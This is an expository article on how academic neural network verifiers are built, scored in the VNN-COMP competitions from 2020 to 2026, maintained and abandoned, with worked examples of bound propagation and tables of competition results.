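# Maintenance, abandonment and reproducibility of academic neural network verification software

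## What neural network verifiers do and what they depend on

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a given region, or to find an input that violates it. Testing cannot give such a proof because even a narrow region, for example one photograph with every pixel free to brighten or darken by one per cent, contains more inputs than anyone could run. Proof matters because accurate image classifiers can change their answer when a picture is altered too slightly for the eye to notice, and because engineers want to use networks in aircraft, cars and power grids.

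*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers. Most come from universities, where a doctoral student typically writes one for a paper or a series of papers. The student builds it on machine-learning libraries, solvers and drivers that other people keep changing after the student graduates. Whether someone else can still run the verifier five years later and trust its results depends partly on what it computes and partly on these dependencies.

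### The verification question

The question has three ingredients in the formulation of Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*: a network N, a pre-condition φ that fixes the allowed inputs, and a post-condition ψ that fixes the acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that

for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ,

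or else produce a counterexample, meaning an allowed input for which the network breaks the specification. For an image classifier, φ might contain every image within a distance ε of a given photograph, and ψ might require that the correct class keeps the highest score. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns aircraft collision avoidance. Its networks take five measurements of an approaching aircraft and choose among five advisories, and one of its properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is dead ahead and closing.

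A much smaller network shows the machinery. It has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. Anyone who looks at the formula for a moment sees that y is just |x|, so it never exceeds 1 and the property holds. A program has to get there from the weights. (The developers at alabsystems ship a network for the same function on the same interval as a test case for their verifier, ny.)

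The way to do this with the least computation is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. In its simplest form, the limits are intervals. Since x lies in [−1, 1], h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 is correct but useless here, because it is more than 1.5. The calculation ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x, so it allows both to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

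The program can fix this by splitting the input range at x = 0. For x in [0, 1], h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is 0, so y is at most 1. For x in [−1, 0], h1 is 0 and h2 lies in [0, 1], so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover all the allowed inputs, which proves that y stays below 1.5. This method, called branch and bound, splits a hard problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until all are settled.

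Modern verifiers start from tighter bounds than intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind α,β-CROWN, which has the best competition record of any current verifier. When a ReLU's input z can range from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the method bounds ReLU(z) above by the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). In the small network ℓ is −1 and u is 1, so h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. When these are added, x cancels, which gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Slopes of 1 for h1 and 0 for h2 give y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1, whereas equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, hence the α in its name.

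On larger networks even these bounds are usually somewhat loose, so verifiers return to splitting. Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that orders its steps by how much computation they need. It first searches for counterexamples, then runs a single pass of bound propagation, and uses branch and bound only if neither gives an answer. The simplest splitting rule halves the longest side of the input region. A more sophisticated rule also weighs each side by how strongly the current bound depends on it. Most of the speed comes from using a GPU, which can bound tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at the same time.

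### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property of the kind it accepts. Interval propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete. For example, when checking whether y stays below 1.5, it returns "unknown" however long it runs.

Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU is either on or off. Once a verifier has fixed that choice for every unit, the network is linear and a solver for linear programs (LPs) can settle the case exactly. A network with n undecided units has at most 2ⁿ cases, so the procedure must end, but it may take a long time. The maximum is 1,024 cases for ten undecided units and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025),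 the developers of the French verifier PyRAT describe it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", which is an important qualification when there can be so many cases.

Suppose the property were instead that y stays below 0.8. Then x = 0.9 is a counterexample, and a few random guesses would probably find one like it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but proofs can't be checked so easily. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the property either, as Brix and colleagues stress, because an attack can fail even when the property is false.

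A program would be unsound if it tried only x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, found no output above 0.5, and then declared "y stays below 0.8" proved. SobolBox works somewhat like this. It samples a network, refines the most promising points by optimisation and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool descriptions reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

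Soundness also depends on the arithmetic used to evaluate the network. Many verifiers treat networks as functions on the real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the computed one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) state in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that such verifiers are not sound for the network as executed. The discrepancy is tiny for most inputs, but it matters when the true margin is also tiny.

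### The software underneath

Installing a verifier also means installing the stack of programs its own code depends on. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual tools vary.

| Layer | Common examples | Who writes it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own code | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum | Doctoral students and their supervisors | Research grants and universities |
| File readers | ONNX packages, VNN-LIB parsers | Company engineers and volunteers for ONNX; verification researchers for VNN-LIB | Technology companies; research grants |
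| Numerical library | PyTorch, JAX, MATLAB | Engineers at Meta and other firms, at Google, at MathWorks | Those companies, and MATLAB's customers |
| LP or MILP solver | Gurobi, GLPK, HiGHS | A software company, the GNU project, a group at Edinburgh | Licence fees, volunteers' time, grants and sponsors |
| GPU driver and toolkit | CUDA | Nvidia | Buyers of Nvidia's chips |
| Operating system | Linux distributions | Companies and volunteers | Mostly companies |

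Funding and staffing increase towards the bottom of the table, and the verifier is at the top. PyTorch's engineers build it for people who train and serve models, and only a small fraction of those users write verifiers. When PyTorch changes, verifier authors have to adapt their code.

Of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, eleven come from universities, one from the French research institute CEA-List and one from an unaffiliated developer. The teams at the top are small. α,β-CROWN had nine people, led by a student and a faculty adviser, though Verified Intelligence, the group that publishes it, also credits contributors at several other universities. NeuralSAT had two people and SobolBox one. Two people at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code doing the programming. If that becomes common,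 writing a verifier will take much less work, but someone will still have to maintain it.

ONNX is a common file format for neural networks, and VNN-LIB is a common format for the properties to be verified. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, adopted both in 2021. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the small network, it would assert that the input is at least −1 and at most 1 and that the output is at least 1.5. The verifier returns "unsat" if no input meets all of these conditions, which means that the property holds, and "sat" if a counterexample exists. Newcomers find it confusing that the file encodes the property's negation. If a program that reads the file reverses an inequality, the verifier will check a different property without any error message.

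Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that developers implemented incompatible variants of it. Each team had to write its own parser or borrow one. The VNN-COMP website pointed entrants to a Python parser by one researcher, David Shriver. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with shared parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml.

ONNX is the harder of the two to define precisely. Verifiers analyse the exported file, not the network in its training framework, so an export error carries over into the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues found that ONNX's documentation described convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition, and referred readers to libraries such as PyTorch for other details. *TorchLean* (2026), a project to formalise neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, points out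 that an operator's meaning also depends on the version of ONNX's operator set. A careful record of a verification run would therefore include the ONNX version, but Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave it out.

The numerical library does the arithmetic, and most current verifiers use PyTorch from Python. The required versions change quickly. The repository for *β-CROWN*, an earlier method that its developers have since merged into α,β-CROWN, is based on Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.8. The library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, auto_LiRPA, now requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, according to Verified Intelligence's *Installation* page, so an environment that follows the older instructions exactly could not run the current library. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) regard the dependence on Python itself as an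 obstacle to long-lived production systems, and have rewritten this kind of bound propagation in C++.

Verifiers use linear programming solvers when bounds alone are not enough. Adding integer variables (mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP) lets such a solver represent the on-or-off choice of a ReLU directly. NeuralSAT uses the commercial solver Gurobi, nnenum uses the free GLPK by default, and α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi only for some benchmarks. The lowest layer of dependencies is the GPU driver and the operating system. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 ran on machines with a GPU, and for those tools a mismatch between driver and library can cause a failure before any of the verifier's own code runs.

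The lower software layers can affect a verifier's answers as well as its installation. To judge counterexamples in 2026, the VNN-COMP organisers fixed the versions of Python, ONNX and ONNX Runtime, which executes the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still pass in one environment and fail in another.

### Four questions to ask of a verifier

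People who say that a verifier "works" may mean that an outsider can download its code, that the software installs, that it reproduces the published results, or that its answers are correct.

Being able to download a tool does not mean it will install or run. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, awards a badge to papers whose artifact (the accompanying code, data and instructions) is permanently available, and states that the artifact need not function. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* study looked for the source code behind 601 papers, then checked separately whether that code would build. VNN-COMP requires entrants to script their whole installation, including licences, but this is good evidence only that a tool installs on one kind of rented machine in one particular summer.

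Reproducibility and correctness are separate properties of a verifier's results. If a paper reported that the three-point sampler above had proved y < 0.8, anyone could rerun the sampler and get the same false output. Conversely, a sound verifier on a slower GPU may run out of time on questions that it settled in the paper, so the rerun doesn't match the published figures even though every answer it gives is correct. Correctness is also the hardest of the four to test because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, nobody knows the true answer to most benchmark questions beforehand.

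The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines three terms for part of this. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same set-up. Reproducibility means that a different team gets it using the authors' own artifacts. Replicability means that a different team gets it using artifacts developed independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the last two terms, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means now. Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) records the earlier usage.

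Replication comes closest to a test of correctness, since two programs written separately are less likely to share a bug. But different verifiers can share code, so their independence is worth checking. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, builds on the same auto_LiRPA library as α,β-CROWN, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the library is free of errors.

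None of these terms describes whether a verifier is maintained. Here, a verifier counts as maintained if its developers have changed it within the past twelve months and it installs on currently supported system software. It counts as dormant if people can still download it but nobody has changed the code for at least two years. The definitions deliberately leave some tools in neither category, such as one last changed eighteen months ago or one that changed last week but will not install. A verifier can also compete without being maintained. Ladner and colleagues list the same code version of NeuralSAT in 2026 as Kaulen and colleagues did in 2025. The entry may have been copied from the old report, or the tool may have run for a second year unchanged.

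## Seven years of competition entries

A verifier can take part in VNN-COMP only if someone gets it running that summer, so the results also show which tools were still being maintained. The table below lists every tool entered from 2020 to 2026. Entrants for the first three years come from a list compiled by Brix and colleagues. Later entrants come from the annual reports by Brix, Bak and colleagues for 2023 (*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*) and 2024 (*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*), Kaulen and colleagues for 2025, and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. Numbers are final places, and a dot marks an entry in 2020, when the organisers did not rank anyone.

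| Tool | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | • | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| NNV | • | 9 | – | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| VeriNet | • | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| PeregriNN | • | – | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| ERAN | • | 3= | – | – | – | – | – |
| OVAL | • | 3= | – | – | – | – | – |
| Venus | • | 7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MIPVerify | • | – | – | – | – | – | – |
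| α,β-CROWN | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marabou | – | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Debona | – | 6 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| NV.jl | – | 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| RPM | – | 11 | – | – | – | – | – |
| DNNF | – | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MN-BaB | – | – | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| CGDTest | – | – | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| FastBATLLNN | – | – | 9 | 7 | – | – | – |
| VeraPak | – | – | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| AveriNN | – | – | 11 | – | – | – | – |
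| PyRAT | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | – | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NeVer2 | – | – | – | – | 6 | – | – |
| CORA | – | – | – | – | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| SobolBox | – | – | – | – | – | 7 | 12 |
| vibecheck | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Bright | – | – | – | – | – | – | 7 |
| n2v | – | – | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | – | – | – | 9 |
| ACT | – | – | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | – | – | – | – | 13 |

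Thirty tools have entered in all. Twenty-four first entered before 2026, and only seven of those were still competing that year. Nine entered once and never returned. nnenum is the only tool that entered every year.

### Who came back

Of the eight tools entered in 2020, only nnenum and NNV remained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Of the twelve entered in 2021, four remained in 2023 and three in 2025 and 2026. The next table gives these counts for every year's entrants.

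| Entrants of | Number | Present in 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 12 | | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | | | | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | | | | | 6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 7 | | | | | | 7 |

A good result did not make a tool more likely to return. ERAN and OVAL shared third place in 2021 and never entered again. Two of the top three tools in 2022 also never competed again: MN-BaB, which came second in its only entry, and VeriNet, which came third after finishing second in 2021. Of the five tools that had reached the top three before 2023, only α,β-CROWN was still competing that year. Marabou came second in 2023 and third in 2024, but it is in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 table. Meanwhile, nnenum has never finished above fourth, and NNV has never finished above fifth.

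Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who wrote nnenum, and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, whose group develops NNV, have co-authored every VNN-COMP report since 2021. In 2026, seven of the thirteen tools, though not α,β-CROWN, had at least one of that year's report authors on their team. People who run a competition have reasons to enter it that other developers lack, such as keeping up the number of entrants, so a long run of entries partly reflects involvement in VNN-COMP.

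Most departures came early. Sixteen of the 31 entries from 2020 to 2022 had no successor the following year, compared with three of the 22 from 2023 to 2025. The organisers automated submission in 2022, which may have made returning easier. Alternatively, the casual entrants may have left by then, leaving the committed teams. There are too few tools to distinguish between the two explanations.

### What a team has to do to enter

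In 2020 the teams ran their own tools on their own computers and sent in the results, so an entry that year shows only that a team could run its own tool. According to Brix and colleagues, the computers had between 4 and 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory.

In 2021 the organisers began running the tools themselves, on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the new requirements: networks in ONNX, properties in VNN-LIB, and scripts to install the tool and run it on a given problem. Installation often failed at first, and the organisers and teams had to debug it together.

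Since 2022, teams have submitted their tools through a web page, giving the address of a code repository, a commit (the identifier of one exact version of the code) and a script for any steps that follow installation, such as obtaining a licence. The system then starts a new AWS machine, runs the installation, tries the tool on selected benchmarks and shuts the machine down. Teams can watch the output live and repeat the process as often as they like. In 2021, teams had to script as much of the installation as possible. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives the current rule, which requires them to script all of it.

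Installing the tool on a new machine is the part of the competition that matters most for upkeep. A developer's own computer accumulates undocumented old libraries and settings, and a tool may depend on them for years without anyone noticing. On an empty machine, a missing package or an expired licence stops the installation, and someone has to fix the problem before the deadline.

The benchmarks have also grown in number, from five in 2020 to twelve scored ones in 2022 and thirty in 2026. The largest network grew from about 856,000 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, and new benchmarks keep adding layer types that some tools cannot read. Eighteen tools registered in 2022 but only eleven competed. Brix and colleagues suspect that many teams could not spare the effort needed to support the formats and so many different benchmarks.

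The ranking adds to this pressure because every benchmark counts equally towards the total. FastBATLLNN is built for one network architecture, so it can enter only one benchmark. It finished ninth of eleven in 2022 and last in 2023, but those places are a poor measure of how well it verifies networks of that type.

### Scoring and the price of an error

In VNN-COMP, an instance is one network with one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown" score 0. (The penalty was 100 points until 2022, when the fastest tools also received small bonuses.) The organisers then express the tool's points on each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points and add up the percentages.

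One error therefore cancels fifteen correct answers, but its effect on the ranking depends on the size of the benchmark. Suppose a rival solves everything and a tool gets every instance right except one, which it gets wrong:

- safeNLP has 1,080 instances. The tool earns 10,790 − 150 = 10,640 points against 10,800, for a benchmark score of 98.5.
- The Challenging Certified Training benchmark has 60. The tool earns 590 − 150 = 440 against 600, for a score of 73.
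- cersyve, a set of control problems, has 12. The tool earns 110 − 150 = −40, which is worse than not entering the benchmark.

Under this rule, a tool whose answer is correct with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive once p exceeds 93.75 per cent. With the old penalty the threshold was about 91 per cent. The increase discourages careless guessing, but a developer who is 95 per cent sure of a result still scores higher on average by reporting it as proved than by admitting uncertainty, although a sound verifier could never make such a guess. Moreover, the organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

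Tools can also lose points for faults unrelated to verification, so a tool that installs, runs and has an active developer can still score 0. NeuralSAT scored 0 in the 2024 regular track and came second a year later. Brix and colleagues explain in the 2024 report that NeuralSAT and CORA had lost points for correct answers written in an unexpected format. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, also scored 0 in 2026, although it had settled 254 instances correctly. Shriver attributes part of the result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

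### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025. One withdrew during the evaluation, and Kaulen and colleagues do not name it. All seven remaining tools returned in 2026, when eleven teams entered thirteen tools in total. Stony Brook and Vanderbilt entered two each.

Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include, and the extended track contains the others. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, for maximum scores of 1,600 and 2,400. The percentages below make the two years easier to compare. For 2025 the scores are those under the stricter of two ways of checking counterexamples. (The more lenient check swaps NNV and nnenum.)

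| Tool | 2025 score | Share of maximum | 2026 score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 98% | 2,344.0 | 98% |
| vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 95% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 77% | 1,813.6 | 76% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 89% | 1,725.5 | 72% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 50% | 1,149.5 | 48% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 62% | 1,055.5 | 44% |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 42% |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 41% |
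| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 28% |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 27% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 46% | 489.3 | 20% |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 37% | 450.8 | 19% |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 0% |

α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV kept roughly the same share of the maximum. The other four returning tools each lost between 17 and 26 percentage points. Penalties account for some of this, but so does the larger set of benchmarks: a tool that covers the same problems as last year falls behind when the organisers add eight more. Vanderbilt's second entry, n2v, is a rewrite of the MATLAB-based NNV in Python, and in its first year it came within 165 points of the original.

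These scores can be compared with those of SuperSimple, a minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a standard gradient attack, then tries bound propagation, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. If neither works, it answers "unknown". It does no branch and bound and ran on a machine without a GPU. Kaulen wanted to see how much a non-expert could achieve with simple techniques, and which benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between good tools.

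SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27 per cent as many. Finding violations has become fairly easy on these benchmarks, and more sophisticated methods help mainly with proofs. SuperSimple also finished ahead of four other tools, including nnenum, so someone choosing a verifier may get more from a short program built on a maintained library than from an older tool that still installs and runs.

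### The move to VNN-LIB 2.0

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. Unlike version 1.0, it can express properties that relate a network's outputs to its inputs, or that involve two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, involves two runs because it requires a larger input to give a larger output.

Benchmark authors had worked around such limits by altering the networks. For a benchmark called LinearizeNN, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak added a connection that copied the inputs to the output layer, where a VNN-LIB file could refer to them. The physical constraints in ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, involved sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the benchmark's developers built the constraints into the network. Both workarounds gave verifiers a more complicated network to read.

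Tools could compete in the regular track without supporting version 2.0, because all 24 benchmarks came in both 1.0 and 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not support a construct. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks came only in 2.0. Only six tools appear in that track's results: α,β-CROWN with 600 points out of 600, vibecheck with 574, PyRAT with 478, NNV with 271, n2v with 178 and CORA with 158.

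The organisers intend to use only version 2.0 in 2027, together with a standard command line for starting a tool. This will mean more work for teams that have relied on the old files. SobolBox's description, for instance, still mentions only version 1.0. The change will also make it harder to compare new tools with those no longer entered. ERAN, OVAL, VeriNet and MN-BaB were withdrawn before version 2.0 existed, so running them on future benchmarks will require converting the properties back to version 1.0, where that is possible, or writing a new reader for the format.

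### Who pays for the machines

With more tools and benchmarks, the AWS bill has become a problem. Ladner and colleagues say they published their evaluation platform as open-source software in 2026 because of the high cost. A team can now install the platform on its own server and test a tool there before submitting it. The platform runs the same sequence of steps as the competition inside a Docker container, which packages a program with its software environment but still depends on the host machine's GPU driver. The organisers add that the platform will make it easier to leave AWS altogether, but acknowledge that their plan assumes every team has a server to use.

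The competition's computing bill isn't published, but the time limits give a rough ceiling for a single pass. For all the 2026 instances, they add up to 147.5 hours per tool. Müller and colleagues put the price of most of the machines at about three dollars an hour in 2022. At that price, a pass could cost up to about $440 for one tool and $5,800 for thirteen. The true cost of a pass is lower, since tools often finish early and many skip some benchmarks, but the teams' test runs are extra.

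The competition's sponsors have changed over the years. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which developed ERAN and MN-BaB, paid for the teams' testing in 2022. CEA-List, which develops PyRAT, paid for computation in 2024. In 2025 it shared the cost with MathWorks, which sells MATLAB, the software that NNV and CORA need. MathWorks and the company SafeIntelligence paid in 2026. The competition depends on organisations with a stake in particular tools, though nothing suggests that any sponsor influenced the results. It also has to secure funding again each year.

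Brix and colleagues suggested in 2023 that VNN-COMP could accept submissions all year round, which would show which tools still work throughout the year instead of once a year. They cautioned that developers could tune their tools to the test instances once these were public, and that nobody had offered to pay for the computing.

### What an entry leaves open

Teams often compete with a different version of their tool from the one outsiders download. The α,β-CROWN team makes a separate competition copy each year and recommends the main version for everything except reproducing the results. The ERAN, Venus and MN-BaB teams did the same. Bak, Liu and Johnson link Marabou's 2021 entry to a repository called "Marabou_private". For VeriNet, which came third in 2022, Müller and colleagues link to an old version and note that the one used in the competition "is not public", so outsiders cannot rerun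 it.

Teams also tune their tools. The rules let them choose settings for each benchmark, and in practice for each network, though the final test instances are generated afterwards. MN-BaB's developers picked its methods by hand for each benchmark. The NNV team used one procedure for all benchmarks in 2023 but has since adapted it to each one. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Brix and colleagues warn that settings can significantly change a tool's performance and are hard to choose without knowing the tool in depth. A user with a new network has no tuned settings to copy and can expect worse results than the competition scores suggest.

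An entry doesn't even prove that the code has changed. NeuralSAT's listed commit is the same for 2025 and 2026, but the listed commits are unreliable. On five earlier occasions a tool had the same commit as the year before:

| Tool | Years | What else the entries contain |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 2021, 2022 | The 2022 description announces new support for max-pooling layers |
| FastBATLLNN | 2022, 2023 | The description is unchanged |
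| NeuralSAT | 2023, 2024 | The 2024 description announces several improvements |
| Marabou | 2023, 2024 | The list of benchmarks is different |
| CORA | 2024, 2025 | The 2025 entry links to a new repository and describes a new refinement method |

CORA's list of benchmarks was also out of date. It named the same nine in both years, but the 2025 results cover fourteen. At least some of these commits were probably left over from the previous year's text. The reports repeat old text elsewhere too. Those for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all describe the range of AWS machines as broader, although the list was identical each time.

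The commit listed for NeuralSAT in 2026 is not enough evidence to say whether the tool changed. The program could have run unchanged, because it entered only the regular track, where every benchmark was still available in the old property format. However, its start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds on the same type of machine, so something in its code or libraries was probably different.

The list of AWS machines should also be read with caution. Since 2023 it has contained a p3 machine with an Nvidia V100 GPU, a g5 machine with an A10G, and an m5 machine without a GPU. No entrant used the p3 from 2023 to 2026, and FastBATLLNN ran in 2023 on a t2 machine that was no longer on the list. The 2026 results show that Amazon still rented out g5 and m5 machines that summer, but not whether it still rented out the p3, which anyone repeating MN-BaB's 2022 result on its original hardware would need.

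Finally, a tool can be absent from a competition without being abandoned. NNV missed 2022 but has entered every year since, and PeregriNN missed 2021 but returned in 2022. ETH Zurich's group replaced ERAN with MN-BaB between one competition and the next, so the group was still working on verification after ERAN disappeared. Marabou's absence since 2024 is also hard to interpret from the tables alone. Haoze Wu, a member of its last competition team, helped write the 2025 and 2026 reports, and a benchmark proposed by the Marabou team was still in use.

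## What happened to individual verifiers when their authors left

Six of the fifteen verifiers in the table below entered the 2026 competition, so each installed on a freshly rented machine that July. The other nine have dropped out or never competed. Each date is that of the tool's latest competition entry, paper or installation instructions, and its code may have changed since. "Possibly dormant" means that this date is more than two years old.

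| Tool | Latest dated sign of work | Developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | July 2026, competition | Nine people at the University of Illinois | Kept by a professor's group |
| CORA | July 2026, competition | Four at the Technical University of Munich | Kept by a professor's group |
| NeuralSAT | July 2026, competition | Two at George Mason University | Kept by a professor's group |
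| nnenum | July 2026, competition | Three at Stony Brook University | Kept by a professor's group |
| NNV | September 2026, paper on version 3 | Nine at Vanderbilt University, two at UT Dallas | Kept by a professor's group, with a successor under way |
| PyRAT | July 2026, competition | Four at CEA-List, one at the company OCamlPro | Kept by a research institute's staff |
| Marabou | July 2024, competition and paper on version 2.0 | Seventeen authors at several institutions | Unclear |
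| VeriNet | 2022, competition | Imperial College London | Possibly taken into a company |
| MN-BaB | 2022, competition, with a later adaptation | SRI Lab, ETH Zurich | Possibly dormant |
| ERAN | 2021, competition | SRI Lab, ETH Zurich | Replaced by MN-BaB |
| OVAL | 2021, competition | OVAL group, Oxford | Possibly dormant |
| MIPVerify | 2020, competition | MIT | Possibly dormant |
| Neurify | 2018, paper | Columbia University | Possibly dormant |
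| Planet | 2017, installation instructions | Rüdiger Ehlers | Possibly dormant |
| Reluplex | 2017, paper | Five authors, all later on Marabou | Replaced by Marabou |

Developers rarely announce that they have stopped maintaining a verifier. The clearest retirement notice for any of these tools is for Reluplex, and it appears on another project's website. *Verifier Backends* lists the verifiers that the developers of Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network should do, have considered connecting to it. On 14 April 2023 they rejected Reluplex as "unmaintained and deprecated in favour of Marabou". They rejected CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, the same day because auto_LiRPA had replaced it.

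The README of *ERAN*, a tool from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, still described it as state-of-the-art in April 2024, nearly three years after its last competition, and had no notice of retirement. The lab told readers that ERAN had absorbed an older analyser, AI2, and asked them to use ERAN for comparisons. It didn't similarly direct ERAN's users to MN-BaB, which had replaced ERAN in the competition in 2022. A newcomer who followed the advice would have compared a new method with a tool that the lab no longer entered in the competition.

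### What a commit date shows

The date of the last commit is the obvious way to check whether a tool is still maintained. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that changes to NNV were last uploaded on 22 January 2026, and it recorded this the same day. It also shows that the owners had not archived the repository, which on GitHub would make it read-only and show visitors a notice. On 10 March the index was failing to connect to GitHub and still had January's data. The developers then entered NNV in the July competition and published a new version in September, so anyone relying on the January record would have missed both.

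A verifier that is still being developed can look abandoned to someone watching only its old repository. Kaulen and colleagues list the nnenum team's 2025 entry in one student's personal GitHub account. Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 entry in another student's account. That entry includes changes that reduce memory use on convolutional layers and add some support for residual connections. CORA's competition code also moved from one team member's account to another's between those two years.

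Project websites also go out of date. In January 2026, the newest paper on Marabou's *Publications* page was from 2020, although *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) had described a new version of the tool at a major conference in July 2024.

A recent commit can also make a tool look better maintained than it is. The commit may only correct a typo in the instructions or adapt the tool for one paper. The SRI Lab's public version of *MN-BaB*, for example, is the 2022 competition entry adapted to check networks trained with SABR, a method for training networks that are easier to verify. The lab needed that change for its own research, so it doesn't show much about whether anyone outside the lab could install the tool. According to the instructions, users should make sure they have access rights to a second repository that the code depends on.

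Developers who last changed their code in 2021 cannot have adapted it to a library released in 2023.

That limit matters less if the software was finished. A verifier for small ReLU networks could in principle be finished, since the mathematics of ReLU doesn't change and the ten ACAS Xu properties have stayed the same since the 2017 Reluplex paper. It would need no new features, but it would still need the old versions of its libraries, so an outsider should check both the last commit and how precisely the developers recorded those versions.

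Vehicle's developers recorded how several verifiers specify their dependencies. Planet's requirements exist only as packages for Ubuntu 17.04, a Linux release that its publisher supported for nine months. OVAL's installation file lists the libraries it needs but doesn't limit their versions, so a new user may get releases much newer than those OVAL's developers last tested. VeriNet's developers supplied a file with the exact version of every dependency, so an outsider could in theory rebuild their environment if the old packages are still online and run on the available hardware.

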